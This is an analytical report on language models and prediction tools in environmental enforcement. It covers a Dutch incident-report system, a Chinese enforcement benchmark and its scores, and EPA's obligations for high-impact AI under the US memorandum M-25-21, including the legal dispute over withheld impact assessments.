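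The monitors also do not measure the substances behind the main enforcement actions, such as benzene, PAHs and heavy metals, so a month of normal dust readings is no evidence that the plants kept within the limits for these substances. Jurkevicius and Hsu note that public data from the chimneys are not available before a formal inspection, and that an inspector needs some sign of a problem to start one. Outdoor readings can provide that sign, but to prove a breach the agency needs measurements at the source, for which companies remain responsible. Provincie Noord-Holland sees a measurement service run by the environmental agencies as the most promising way for the government to improve this arrangement.

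Jurkevicius and Hsu did not involve any inspectors in the study or contact OD NZKG, and they found no public record of which incidents inspectors had considered worth investigating. They could therefore test whether the reports rested on the evidence and cited the right plant's rules, but not whether the recommendations were correct. They chose not to publish the reports on individual incidents, partly because these might imply that the company had broken its permit. Withholding them is fair to the company, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

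The monthly recommendation is the least useful part of the system for these two plants. OD NZKG already has them under enhanced supervision and plans to withdraw their permits, so it has little need for an LLM to suggest an investigation. With 74 incidents in a month, inspectors would gain more from knowing which five to look at first. Several inspectors could rank the March incidents without seeing the system's output, and the researchers could then compare those rankings with each other and with the system's.

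### Where experts would come in

Jurkevicius and Hsu want the environmental service's experts to help design the next version as well as check its output. The experts would confirm which conditions apply to which plant and whether they are still valid. This is the easiest proposal to carry out, since there are only 42 conditions and the service issued them. It would also provide an independent check of the labels behind the 0% result, which have not had one.

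Other proposals would have experts choose the monitors and pollutants that best indicate what the chimneys emit, improve the model that links incidents to readings and complaints, and decide when complaints should trigger a follow-up inspection. That last decision is partly political because it determines how much a resident's account should count when no instrument confirms it, so residents should have a say too.

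The experts would also help write quality measures suited to inspectors' work, since the standard ones missed the wrong-plant citations. Jurkevicius and Hsu would like the service to provide records of past investigation decisions, which they could use to train the model further. The records would also make it possible to compare the recommendations with what inspectors did, which is not yet possible.

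Training a model on past decisions is riskier, because those decisions were not always good. In a 2023 statement, OD NZKG acknowledged that before 2020 it had done too little with residents' reports about the steelworks' impact on their surroundings. A model trained on decisions from those years could learn to overlook similar complaints. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reviewing old cases again before training, and by recording why each one did or did not deserve an investigation.

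## WuYu-EnvLE-Bench: a test of models on Chinese enforcement cases

The IJmuiden researchers had no record of inspectors' decisions, so they could not check whether their system's recommendations were right. A benchmark avoids this problem by pairing each question with a reference answer. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 models on 2,521 questions made from Chinese enforcement cases. In the July 2026 results, the models did well at applying rules to settled facts but badly at working out the facts from the evidence.

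Earlier tests mostly measured textbook knowledge. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote 936 multiple-choice questions on university course material for *EnviroExam*, and 19 of the 31 models they tested passed after seeing five worked examples. An enforcement officer needs such knowledge but also has to decide which documents in a case file to believe.

### From case files to questions

Yang and colleagues started from complaints, inspection records, monitoring reports, photographs, interview transcripts and penalty decisions. They removed identifying details and reduced each case to a brief that set out who did what, when and where, along with the evidence, the law and the outcome. They used the briefs to produce questions for 14 tasks, gave each question a reference answer and a marking rubric, and reviewed all of them by hand. Experts from an appraisal centre of China's environment ministry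 advised the project.

The cases are real, but much of the material the models read was made for the test, and real files may be messier. The researchers rewrote briefs as complaints a resident might phone in, generated the interviews and simulated the faults in the monitoring data. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, wrote the contradictory documents, which people then checked. Writing them gave it no obvious advantage, since several other models found more of the contradictions.

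The tasks cover three stages of a case: before the inspection, during the investigation and afterwards, when the authority decides on a penalty. For tasks with fixed answers, software compares the model's answer with the reference answer. An LLM marks most of the open answers, but Yang and colleagues do not say which one.

The table gives the scores out of 100 for GPT-5.5, which did best overall, and the range of scores across the five leading models. The other four are Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max, Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

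| Stage | Task | GPT-5.5 | Range for the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Judge whether a complaint is worth checking | 63.9 | 52.8–83.9 |
| Before | Plan an inspection | 86.9 | 27.8–86.9 |
| Before | Find warnings in online posts | 55.8 | 45.8–55.8 |
| Before | Find anomalies in monitoring data | 70.4 | 63.1–70.4 |
| During | Spot an evasive answer | 63.9 | 61.7–65.0 |
| During | Spot evasion across a whole interview | 56.1 | 53.6–61.4 |
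| During | Extract evidence | 97.3 | 66.5–97.3 |
| During | Find contradictions | 26.4 | 22.5–29.1 |
| During | Combine evidence into a statement of facts | 23.6 | 23.6–49.5 |
| After | Name the type of penalty | 88.9 | 82.8–89.4 |
| After | Decide whether to punish | 55.9 | 50.8–67.8 |
| After | Follow a change in the law | 76.9 | 69.9–77.6 |
| After | Judge whether a penalty is too harsh or too lenient | 75.6 | 70.4–75.6 |
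| After | Derive the penalty step by step | 84.6 | 80.1–85.3 |

The overall score is the mean of the three stage means:

overall score = (mean before + mean during + mean after) / 3

For GPT-5.5 this gives (69.3 + 53.5 + 76.4) / 3 = 66.4. The formula weights the stages equally, so each of the five investigation tasks counts for one-fifteenth of the total. If GPT-5.5 had found every contradiction, its overall score would have risen by only about five points. An agency choosing a model should therefore look at the scores for the tasks it wants the model to do.

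### A false vehicle test and a pig farm

Yang and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two cases. In the first, a vehicle inspection company had issued 431 false reports and charged 37,500 yuan for them. The models had to choose the penalties from a list, and the correct answer was a fine and confiscation of the fees. The paper compares three models' answers to this case, and all three were correct, including that of the small Qwen3.5-9B.

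The second case concerns wastewater from a pig farm. The file describes a storage pond lined with black membrane, an open channel, a pit pond, a fermentation bed and the results of a rapid water test. The models had to separate valid evidence from contradictory or unreliable material. According to the reference answer, documents 6, 7 and 8 were contradictory or unreliable because the sampling point was in the wrong place, descriptions of whether the treatment facilities were running conflicted, and the rapid test lacked adequate procedures.

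Each of these could undermine a penalty. Water from a pond that also collects rain or runoff does not show what the farm discharged. Whether the treatment was running helps determine what the farm did wrong, and a poorly conducted rapid test may have given a false reading. Qwen3.6-27B found all three problems. GPT-5.5 identified some of the conflicts but missed the problem with the sampling location, while Qwen3.5-9B tended to accept everything as valid.

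### Why the facts are harder than the rules

In the vehicle case, the brief states what the company did, the law sets a consequence for each act, and the possible answers are given, so the model only has to match them. To find a contradiction, however, the model has to compare documents, because no single document contains it. Eight documents make 28 pairs, and any pair may conflict on a time, a place, a number or the state of a machine. When two documents conflict, the model also has to decide which one to trust.

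A sample question about another livestock farm shows what this involves. Official samples from the farm's outlet averaged 0.87 mg/L of phosphate, against a limit of 0.5. The farm's own online monitor averaged 0.31 on the same day. The monitor's report looks normal, but there is no calibration record, and the probe was about three metres downstream, where other water might have diluted the discharge. The manager said the farm had bought no treatment chemicals in the past 30 days, but a purchase record shows that two tonnes of a treatment chemical arrived two weeks before the inspection. The warehouse keeper said the chemical was for another use but had no records to prove it.

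The reader needs some idea here of how people sample water and what a genuine record normally contains. Knowing the phosphate limit helps little. An operator needs the same skill to suspect an oxygen sensor that always reads 2.0 mg/L.

The sample question is easier than a real file in one respect, because the brief presents the official figures as fact and the conflicting monitor data, laboratory report and purchase record all come from the farm. A model could do well on such questions by always accepting the agency's figures. In practice, an inspector can also sample in the wrong place, and an agency would want to find that error before the company's lawyer raises it.

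### How much of the gap comes from the marking

The gap between the two kinds of task is probably smaller than the scores suggest, because Yang and colleagues marked contradictions much more strictly. To pass, a model had to list exactly the right valid documents and exactly the right contradictory ones, and explain each conflict correctly. Suppose a model sorts each document correctly 85% of the time and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of sorting all eight correctly is

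0.85⁸ = 27%

That is about what the leading models scored. A model that got 85% of the documents right could therefore still score in the twenties. Scores were much higher for extracting evidence, where a model could pass by finding 80% of the points in the reference answer.

Strict marking makes sense for enforcement, since one bad sample can make a case fail. But as with the Chat-ISV ratings, the kind of mistake matters. A model that misses one weak document out of eight can still help an officer who reads the file, while one that accepts every document is no help, yet both get zero for the question. Scoring each document would show the difference.

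Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size) all scored exactly 86.1 for naming the penalty type when they answered without reasoning first. Perhaps each nearly always chose "fine", and a fine alone was the right answer in about 86% of the cases. If so, the leading models' scores of 83 to 89 would show little legal skill. The paper does not give the score for always answering "fine", which would show whether this is the case.

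The models had trouble with discretion as well as with evidence. The leading models scored only 51 to 68 on deciding whether to punish at all, which is also a question about applying the law. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no answers right if the two answers were equally common, although a judge also checked the reasoning. In one question, a water reclamation plant had discharged 31 mg/L of chemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution, against a permit limit of 30. The rule and the facts are both clear, and the difficulty is deciding whether so small a breach deserves a penalty.

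The scores for combining evidence are the hardest to interpret. GPT-5.5 was the best at extracting evidence but scored only 23.6 for combining it, below the 37.9 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with reasoning switched on. MiniMax M3, which was poor at extraction, scored highest at 65.4. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores to models failing to connect facts into a chain of proof. In one case, a tyre repair shop had sold used oil illegally. GPT-5.5 mostly reconstructed what happened, while Qwen3.6-27B linked the buyer's truck and oil pump, seven barrels of oil, the missing labels and an admission of earlier sales into an argument that the shop had broken the law.

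This may be a real weakness, but the judge's preferences could also have contributed. The sample instructions for this task ask for a chronological statement of facts without subjective comments, which is fairly close to a reconstruction of events. Officers could mark a sample of the same answers to show whether they agree with the judge.

Despite these reservations, GPT-5.5's mistake over the pig farm is worrying, because a report that relied on the misplaced sample could look sound. The IJmuiden reports that cited the other plant's rules also looked sound. An officer who uses a model to prepare a case should check where each sample and reading came from before looking at the legal reasoning.

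### When reasoning first helps

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers often call thinking mode. Yang and colleagues compared the same models with this mode on and off. With it on, the overall score of MiniMax M3 rose from 54.3 to 58.3 and that of DeepSeek V4-Pro from 58.2 to 60.2, but that of GLM 5.1 fell from 58.9 to 55.9, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 also scored slightly lower.

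The effects on single tasks were much larger. DeepSeek's score for judging complaints rose from 52.2 to 83.9 when it reasoned before answering. In one complaint, the caller had heard from a relative, who had heard from villagers, that a livestock farm somewhere west of a town was discharging black water. Without reasoning first, DeepSeek recommended an inspection and tracing the source with drones. When it reasoned first, it identified the report as hearsay with no exact place or time, and recommended contacting the caller for details before sending anyone.

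By contrast, reasoning often lowered scores for extracting evidence. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 64.8 to 16.5. In a case about dust and fumes from a workshop, it found all 12 pieces of evidence without reasoning and 11 with it. Its answer with reasoning also included arguments that the company had broken the law and claims that the documents did not support. One of these claims described a pungent smell in one corner of the workshop, which would be a severe error in a penalty decision.

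Small score differences between the two modes mean little. In its default setting, GPT-5.5 scored 63.9 on judging complaints, lower than with reasoning on (78.3) or off (75.0). Grok 4.3 also scored lowest in its default setting. The default presumably resembles one of the other two settings, so something other than reasoning, such as chance or inconsistent marking, may have moved these scores by ten points or more. On finding contradictions, reasoning raised some models' scores by a few points and lowered others'.

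### Smaller models and newer ones

Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, scored 61.0 overall, 5.4 points less than GPT-5.5. Planning inspections accounts for 3.3 of those points. An agency can run a model of this size on its own computers, which helps keep case files confidential. Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters scored much lower, at 35 to 48 overall.

Yang and colleagues conclude that extra size brings little beyond about 27 to 35 billion parameters. They point out that the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored only 56.1, but it belongs to an older generation than Qwen3.6-27B, so the comparison mixes size with age. Qwen3.5-27B is from the same generation as the larger model, and its task scores give an overall score of 55.3. The larger model is almost fifteen times its size but scored less than a point higher, while Qwen3.6-27B scored nearly six points higher at the same size. This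 comparison is still imperfect, because the larger model uses only 17 billion of its parameters at a time.

Newer models have replaced most of those in the test, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so anyone using these results now needs to consider how scores change between generations. In the test, the newer generation improved mainly at planning inspections and finding anomalies. On contradictions, Qwen3.6-27B scored 27.5, compared with 29.7 for Qwen3.5-27B, a difference of four questions. Newer models may not do better on that task, but one pair of models is weak evidence that they don't. An agency would need to run the questions on the model it intends to use.

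### A change in the law

The reference answers may also be out of date. Fujian Department of Finance's *以法典之力护碧水蓝天 以法治之基筑生态屏障* (2026) describes China's new Ecological and Environmental Code, which has 1,242 articles and replaced ten laws, including the Environmental Protection Law. The Code took effect on 15 August 2026, weeks after the benchmark appeared. Some penalties that were correct in July may now be wrong or rest on repealed articles, so experts should check the answers before anyone reruns the test.

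One task gives an idea of how models might handle the Code. It presents the same case twice, with a different version of the law each time. In one example, a group had dumped at least 300 cubic metres of industrial wastewater in an abandoned fishpond, then cleaned it up. It was their first violation, and the authority judged the harm minor. Under the first version of the law, the authority may waive the penalty, but under the second it must impose a lighter one.

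The five leading models passed 70% to 78% of these questions. On more than a fifth of the questions, even the best of the five misapplied at least one version of a rule that was in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the five, passed about 86%. Retrieval can supply the new Code to a model that learned the old laws, but an officer still needs to check that the model followed it.

The results are a weaker guide to how models would handle cases in other countries. Dutch and American cases, for example, have different procedures, penalties and standards of proof, and the models may know those laws better or worse. The difficulty of comparing documents is more likely to carry over, because a sample taken in the wrong place is poor evidence in any country.

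### What Chinese authorities use

Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that on-site checks fell by nearly 40% in 2025 while the rate at which they uncovered problems rose. China's environment ministry attributes this to satellites, AI and big data. However, the rate rises almost automatically when inspectors skip the least suspicious sites. After a 40% cut in checks, it has to rise by about two-thirds for inspectors to find the same number of problems.

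The Shenzhen Ecology and Environment Bureau's 2026 enforcement plan, *2026年深圳市生态环境执法计划*, requires staff to respond online to every alert from its monitoring platforms and see it through to a conclusion. *AI transforms China's conservation efforts* (Hou, 2026) says the ministry has also reported pilot projects that cut the labour costs of biodiversity monitoring by 90%. These accounts describe monitoring and the detection of possible violations, but none mentions a language model that weighs evidence or recommends a penalty.

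CCPIT's *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Water Resources, which is separate from the environment ministry, had a model cleared under China's rules for generative AI in August. The digital subsidiary of CECEP (2026), an environmental services group, says it has built DeepSeek's model into its software, but this does not show that any enforcement authority uses it.

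The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the national planning commission, list "assisted law enforcement" among suitable uses of large models. Under the guidelines, a model may help officers record case data, find leads, write case reports, and look up laws and similar cases. It may also recommend how to handle a case. Departments may train specialised models for this work, but county governments should generally use the models of the government above them instead of building their own.

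The guidelines give models a "supportive" role and require on-screen warnings about their limitations. They also call for reasonable measures against invented facts, such as manual review, automatic controls on the output and cross-checking between several models. Because the guidelines are a reference for government departments and not a law, a legal duty to have a person decide each penalty would have to come from binding rules such as the Administrative Penalty Law.

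The Fujian Department of Ecology and Environment's *福建省生态环境行政处罚裁量规则* (2026), the province's new rules on environmental penalties, cite that law and require penalties to be based on facts and match the seriousness of the violation. Yang and colleagues likewise want qualified officers to review every output. Cross-checking between models would be a poor substitute for this review where evidence conflicts, because no model in their test passed a third of the contradiction questions. If several models accept the same misplaced sample, their agreement will make the mistake look more convincing.

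## The US Environmental Protection Agency and its high-impact AI tools

China's guidelines let a model recommend how to handle a case, provided that its role stays "supportive". The US rule for federal agencies depends instead on how much a decision is based on the model's output. The White House Office of Management and Budget sent this rule to all federal agencies in April 2025, in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which is also known by its number, M-25-21. The memorandum binds EPA but not state agencies, so it does not cover South Carolina's Permit Pro or Virginia's application checker.

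### The "principal basis" test

AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, including civil rights, privacy, access to government services, critical infrastructure, and human health and safety. An agency therefore has to consider both how much the decision depends on the output and what the decision affects. Software that corrects the spelling in a permit is not high-impact, even if the permit affects health, because the decision to issue the permit does not depend on the corrections.

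The phrase "a principal basis" means that a decision can have several principal bases. OMB also states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as forecasting crime or controlling the safety functions of critical infrastructure. Pollution permits and plant inspections are not on the list, so EPA must apply the general definition to them. If an agency decides that a use in a listed category is not high-impact, it must record the decision in writing and publish a summary of its reasons.

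### What an agency must do before using a high-impact tool

The agency must first test the tool in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice. If a supplier will not reveal how its model works, the agency has to put questions to the model and examine the answers. It must also complete an impact assessment, which covers:

- the tool's purpose and its expected benefit compared with the existing process
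- the quality of the data and their suitability for the task
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- costs, and a schedule for repeating the assessment
- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the tool
- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

The signature gives the rule much of its force, since it ties a named official to the decision to rely on the tool.

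Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide suitable human oversight. People affected by a decision should be able to get a timely human review and, where appropriate, appeal. The public should be able to send feedback. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were doing all this, and must stop using any high-impact tool that does not comply.

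The requirements have two main exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, people can opt out where possible, and staff follow the minimum practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The memorandum itself gives the public no rights, so a company or resident cannot sue EPA solely for skipping an assessment.

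### EPA's 82 uses

EPA first published its 2025 *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* in February 2026. *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig in the National Law Review, counts 82 numbered items, not all of them public. Many are everyday tools for scheduling meetings, comparing documents or answering requests for technical support. The inventory includes pilots, plans and retired projects as well as tools in use. The table shows the seven uses the firm singles out.

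| Item | What the tool does | Stage | EPA's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | Ranks large hazardous-waste generators for inspection | In use | High-impact |
| 43 | Reviews records on lead paint | Planned | High-impact |
| 46 | Picks out segments of surveillance video for investigators | Pilot | Presumed high-impact, but EPA decided it is not |
| 57 | Summarises public comments and drafts replies | Pilot | Not high-impact |
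| 60 | Extracts data from pesticide registration documents | Planned | Not high-impact |
| 66 | Finds the substantive points in comments on proposed rules | Planned | Not high-impact |
| 76 | Ranks scientific papers for reviews of air quality standards | In use | Not high-impact |

*EPA AI Strategies for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Maslin, 2025), written by EPA's chief AI officer, describes who oversees these tools. A board chaired by the deputy administrator sets priorities and approves policy. A subcommittee drawn from EPA's offices maintains the inventory and oversees the controls on high-impact uses. EPA also has a secure chatbot for its staff and "Rules of Behavior" for generative AI. Environmental Health News' *EPA eyes artificial intelligence to speed up chemical safety reviews* reports that EPA policy requires a person to verify every AI-generated conclusion. The value of this rule depends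 on what counts as verifying, which could mean anything from a quick read to redoing the calculation.

The planned lead-paint tool is the closest to the enforcement work in the Chinese benchmark. It would examine documents, photos and videos of renovation work, and check leases for breaches of the rules on disclosing lead. EPA also intends to use AI to draft enforcement actions, though it thinks government staff should make the final decision. If a landlord keeps the signed lead disclosure in a separate file and the tool sees only the lease, the draft might wrongly accuse the landlord of failing to disclose. A lawyer could correct this at a hearing, but a small landlord might prefer to pay a modest penalty, so EPA would need to catch the mistake before sending anything.

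### Ranking hazardous-waste sites for inspection

EPA's only high-impact tool in use is a prediction model, not a language model. It ranks large quantity generators, the sites that produce the most hazardous waste, by the likelihood of a violation. EPA trained it on past compliance data. The description fits a model that researchers at the University of Chicago's E&E Lab developed with EPA. EPA then introduced that model across the national hazardous-waste programme.

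Past inspection records suggested that the model would raise the "hit rate", the share of inspections that uncover a severe violation, by 46%. But *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, the research paper on the model, notes that these records covered only about 2% of sites. Inspectors had not chosen those sites at random, so the model's performance on them was a poor guide to how it would perform at other sites. EPA staff were also unconvinced, and the researchers proposed a field test in which EPA and the model each picked sites to inspect.

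According to preliminary slides from the University of Chicago (2019), inspectors found violations at 22% of the sites EPA chose and 40% of the sites the model chose. At those rates, 100 inspections from the model's list would uncover about 18 more violations than 100 from EPA's. The lab reports an 82% improvement, which matches these rates, while the research paper gives 79%. Inspectors visited the sites the model had picked, which makes this much stronger evidence than a test on old records.

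The ranking matters most when EPA cannot inspect every site. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2026) describes a plan for inspectors to visit 20% of large generators in each state every year, which would cover all of them within five years. If inspectors met that target, the ranking would change only the order of the visits. But E&E News' *Watchdog* reports that they reached only 5,499 of 6,827 sites between 2020 and 2024. The other 1,328 had no inspection, and a site that keeps ranking low could remain uninspected.

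Officials found violations at 4,661 of the inspected sites, or 85%. This is far above the hit rates in the field test, probably because the model predicts severe violations and the 85% includes minor ones. Because violations are so common, a list of sites predicted to have broken any rule at all would be of little help.

EPA could choose some inspections at random to estimate how many polluters the model ranks too low. The results would also give the model new data on sites that inspectors would otherwise not visit.

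It is also unclear how readily inspectors follow such rankings when they have a choice. J-PAL's *The Robot Made Me Do It* describes a trial the researchers have proposed for a similar Clean Air Act model. They would give inspectors access to the model in stages, then use surveys and interviews to learn how the inspectors' beliefs and methods changed.

### How targeting moves inspections between communities

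A better hit rate does not show which communities benefit. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021) studied this question for water pollution in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*. EPA had set out to halve the rate of "significant noncompliance" with the Clean Water Act between 2019 and 2022, and the researchers built prototype models to see whom such a programme would target.

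The programme excluded some plants before any prediction was made. It included those with an individual permit, written for one discharger, but not those with a general permit, which covers many similar dischargers. General permits applied to 42% of sewage treatment plants. States choose between the two types largely by habit, and neighbouring Virginia and North Carolina handled similar plants differently.

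The roughly 37,800 facilities with general permits, which EPA excluded, were in areas where minorities made up 24% of the population on average, compared with about 19% for the 28,300 facilities with individual permits. The areas around the excluded facilities were also more densely populated. By excluding facilities based on permit type, EPA directed attention away from minority communities, and a more accurate model would not have changed that.

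The other effect depends on what the model predicts. A plant can enter significant noncompliance by exceeding a limit by a set margin twice within two quarters. The margin is 40% for conventional pollutants such as nitrogen and 20% for toxic ones such as most metals. Four smaller breaches in the same period also count. A classification model predicts whether a plant will fall into this category. A regression model predicts how far the plant will exceed its limits, which Benami and colleagues measured as

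score = sum of (% over limit / 40) for conventional pollutants + sum of (% over limit / 20) for toxic pollutants

Suppose two plants each exceed their nitrogen limit twice, one by 44% each time and the other by 400% each time. Each counts as one violator, but their scores are 2.2 and 20. In practice, among individual permits in significant noncompliance that reported nitrogen, the half with the smallest excesses accounted for 1.8% of the total percentage over the limits, while a single permit accounted for 40%.

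The researchers trained both models on the same 27 kinds of information, such as past discharges and location, and selected the same number of facilities with each.

| | Ranked by chance of violation | Ranked by predicted excess |
|---|---|---|
| Share in significant noncompliance | 97% | 87% |
| Excess over limits | 116% | 210% |
| Minority share of local population | 16.7% | 19% |
| People per square mile nearby | About 400 | Nearly 700 |

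Ranking facilities by chance of violation finds more violators, while ranking them by excess finds worse violators in more crowded areas. The minority share differed by a modest 2.3 percentage points between the two lists, and local incomes were about the same. But the lists shared about half their facilities, so the gap in minority share was about twice as large among the rest.

Ranking by excess better fits the purpose of protecting rivers, but this version has weaknesses. Its predictions had a typical error of 240, compared with 288 for guessing the average every time, and it did worst on the extreme cases that matter most. The percentage over the limit is also an imperfect measure of harm because, as Benami and colleagues acknowledge, the score treats 50% too much nitrogen from a small plant the same as 50% too much phosphorus from a large one.

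The hazardous-waste model raises the same issue, because its hit rate counts every severe violation equally. The 82% improvement does not show whether the model finds the violations that do the most damage, or which neighbourhoods gain or lose inspections. The impact assessment should cover at least the model's possible effects on civil rights. EPA may soon pay less attention to such effects elsewhere. *EPA to trim environmental justice rules* (Bogardus, 2026) reports that in August the agency sent for review a rule that could end its analysis of "disparate impacts", which it has used to check that federal help reaches disadvantaged communities.

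### When staff adopt a draft unchanged

EPA's regional office for the northern Rockies and plains, Region 8, is testing generative AI to summarise public comments and draft replies. EPA does not class this use as high-impact, on the grounds that the output is not the principal basis for a decision. That reasoning is convincing if staff read the comments themselves and use the summary to navigate them, but less so if they read only the summary.

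Suppose EPA proposes to renew the permit in the earlier river example with the old ammonium limit of 5.0 mg/L, and 2,000 people comment. Most complain about smells. One hydrologist attaches records showing that the river's dry-weather flow has halved, which would lower the correct limit to 3.2 mg/L. The tool files the comment under "general concerns about the river" and drafts a reply saying that EPA has considered river conditions. Staff approve the reply unchanged, and the limit stays at 5.0 mg/L.

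EPA staff calculated the limit before the tool was involved, but they decided to keep it after the comments came in because they believed nobody had raised a serious objection. That belief came from the summary, so the summary was a principal basis for the decision to keep the limit. Since the limit protects health and the river, this use would meet the definition of high-impact AI.

A careful reviewer may read the hydrologist's records, recalculate the limit, find the draft correct and leave it alone, so an unchanged draft does not prove that nobody checked it. It matters whether staff examined the evidence independently, but this cannot be determined from the description in an inventory. EPA would need to record how often staff open the original comments and how often they change the drafts.

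EPA's classification of the hazardous-waste model also weakens its case. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, EPA stresses that inspectors and scientists make the final enforcement decisions, yet it still classes the model's ranking as high-impact. EPA therefore cannot distinguish the comment tool on the ground that a person can overrule its output. Under the memorandum, AI translation is also presumed to be high-impact when it is used in an interaction that directly informs an agency's decision. Like a translation, a summary comes between what a member of the public wrote and what an official reads, but it leaves out far more.

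Pressure to rely on the drafts is growing. EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) reports that EPA already uses AI to sort and summarise thousands of comments on proposed rules, work that used to take months and often required contractors. It also reports a planned cut in staff from 16,155 to 12,448. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's EPA Develops New AI Tool to Aid Staff, Not Decide Policy*, Young, an EPA official, describes doing in ten minutes what would typically take "weeks to months". An office that plans its workload around such savings will leave little time for reading the original documents.

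Reclassifying the pilot might change little at first because of the exemption for pilots, but it would matter if EPA introduced the tool more widely. EPA could sensibly treat sorting comments as low-impact and drafting replies about health limits as high-impact. It could test the tool on old cases in which staff had already identified the important comments, and count how many the tool missed.

### The dispute over the impact assessments

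The assessments might answer many of these questions, but EPA has refused to release them. On 5 March 2026, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and its counsel, the Free Information Group, filed a series of Freedom of Information Act requests. PEER wanted to know whether EPA was using AI to evaluate chemical safety, and whether it was using AI to analyse employees' communications and report sentiment against President Trump (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *PEER Seeks Information on EPA's Use of AI*).

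The dispute concerns the request on chemical assessments, which included AI screening tools used for seven chemicals. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), the only relevant records EPA found were the inventory, which was already public, and its "Final Impact assessments for high-impact EPA AI tools", which it withheld under the deliberative process privilege. EPA said it had no records in 13 other categories, including general AI rules. The lack of records on general rules is surprising given the "Rules of Behavior" in EPA's own strategy, although the wording of the request may explain it.

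The privilege protects documents that advise on a decision before an agency makes it, so that staff can speak frankly. EPA's public position is known only through PEER's account, but there is a reasonable case for it. Officials complete an assessment before they deploy a tool, and it includes a colleague's criticisms, which the colleague might soften if they expected them to become public. Even an assessment labeled "final" might be privileged. In a 2021 case about an EPA rule on cooling water, the Supreme Court held that the last version of a draft can be privileged if the agency did not treat it as its settled position.

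PEER argues that the public pays for these tools and has a right to know how they affect health, safety and rights. The contents of the assessments also give PEER a good legal argument. The signature accepting the risk records a decision, and the hazardous-waste tool is already in use. Much of the rest, such as the data, costs and test results, should be factual, and the Act generally requires agencies to release facts that they can separate from protected advice. EPA could black out the reviewer's opinions and publish the rest. EPA might also have grounds to withhold details that would help a company avoid inspection, but PEER's account does not mention that argument.

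PEER and the Free Information Group announced their appeal to EPA on 15 September. Agencies normally have 20 working days to decide such appeals, after which the requester can go to court. No outcome had been reported by early December 2026. Until EPA releases the assessments, voluntarily or under a court order, outsiders cannot learn who accepted the risk or check whether EPA tested the hazardous-waste ranking for effects on different communities.

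### The duty to give reasons

Courts can still review many of the decisions EPA makes with these tools. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that proposes a rule must usually invite comments, consider them and explain the final rule. A court can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court said that an agency must examine the relevant data, connect the facts to its choice and not ignore an important aspect of the problem. Courts also expect agencies to answer significant comments.

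This duty does not forbid an agency to draft with AI. If EPA staff check a draft and its reasons are sound, a court has no obvious ground to reject it because software wrote the first version. In the river example, EPA would have failed to answer evidence that the limit was wrong, and a court could send the permit back whether an official or a language model had overlooked the evidence. A court would probably not do so over a missed comment that could not have affected the result, because courts disregard harmless errors.

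Invented evidence would be a more obvious failure. If an AI draft cites a nonexistent study to support a limit, that part of the explanation is unsupported. A court would then ask whether the remaining evidence was enough.

Plausible reasons that are not the agency's own are harder to detect. A language model can defend a limit of 5.0 mg/L as fluently as one of 3.2 mg/L, so an official could choose a limit for one reason and publish a different reason supplied by the model. In 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the explanation was contrived. The challengers had obtained internal documents, but courts normally rely on the record that the agency provides.

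Older cases deal with officials who rely on other people's summaries. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed assistants to sift and analyse the evidence first. EPA could argue that an AI summary is the same kind of help. A challenger could respond that a human assistant can be asked why a comment was left out, and that an official who adopts both the summary and the reply to comments unchanged has not considered the evidence. The challenger would struggle to prove that the official had not considered it, because in a 1941 *Morgan* decision the Court discouraged questioning officials about how they reached a decision.

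SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn courts may overturn actions associated with AI. This is a practical concern for EPA. *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that the agency said it might use AI to help read and respond to comments on certain rules, while it was rushing to repeal major climate regulations. If a court sent such a rule back, the delay could far exceed the time saved on the comments. National Law Review also expects disputes over whether a "human in the loop" counts as meaningful oversight.

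EPA's best protection would be a record that shows its staff's own work. The agency could keep the model version, the instructions, the output and the edits, and note which original comments the reviewer read. Bergeson & Campbell ask how EPA will document AI's influence in its records, and whether companies will be able to understand and reproduce the results. Residents near a plant need the same information to challenge a limit that is too loose.

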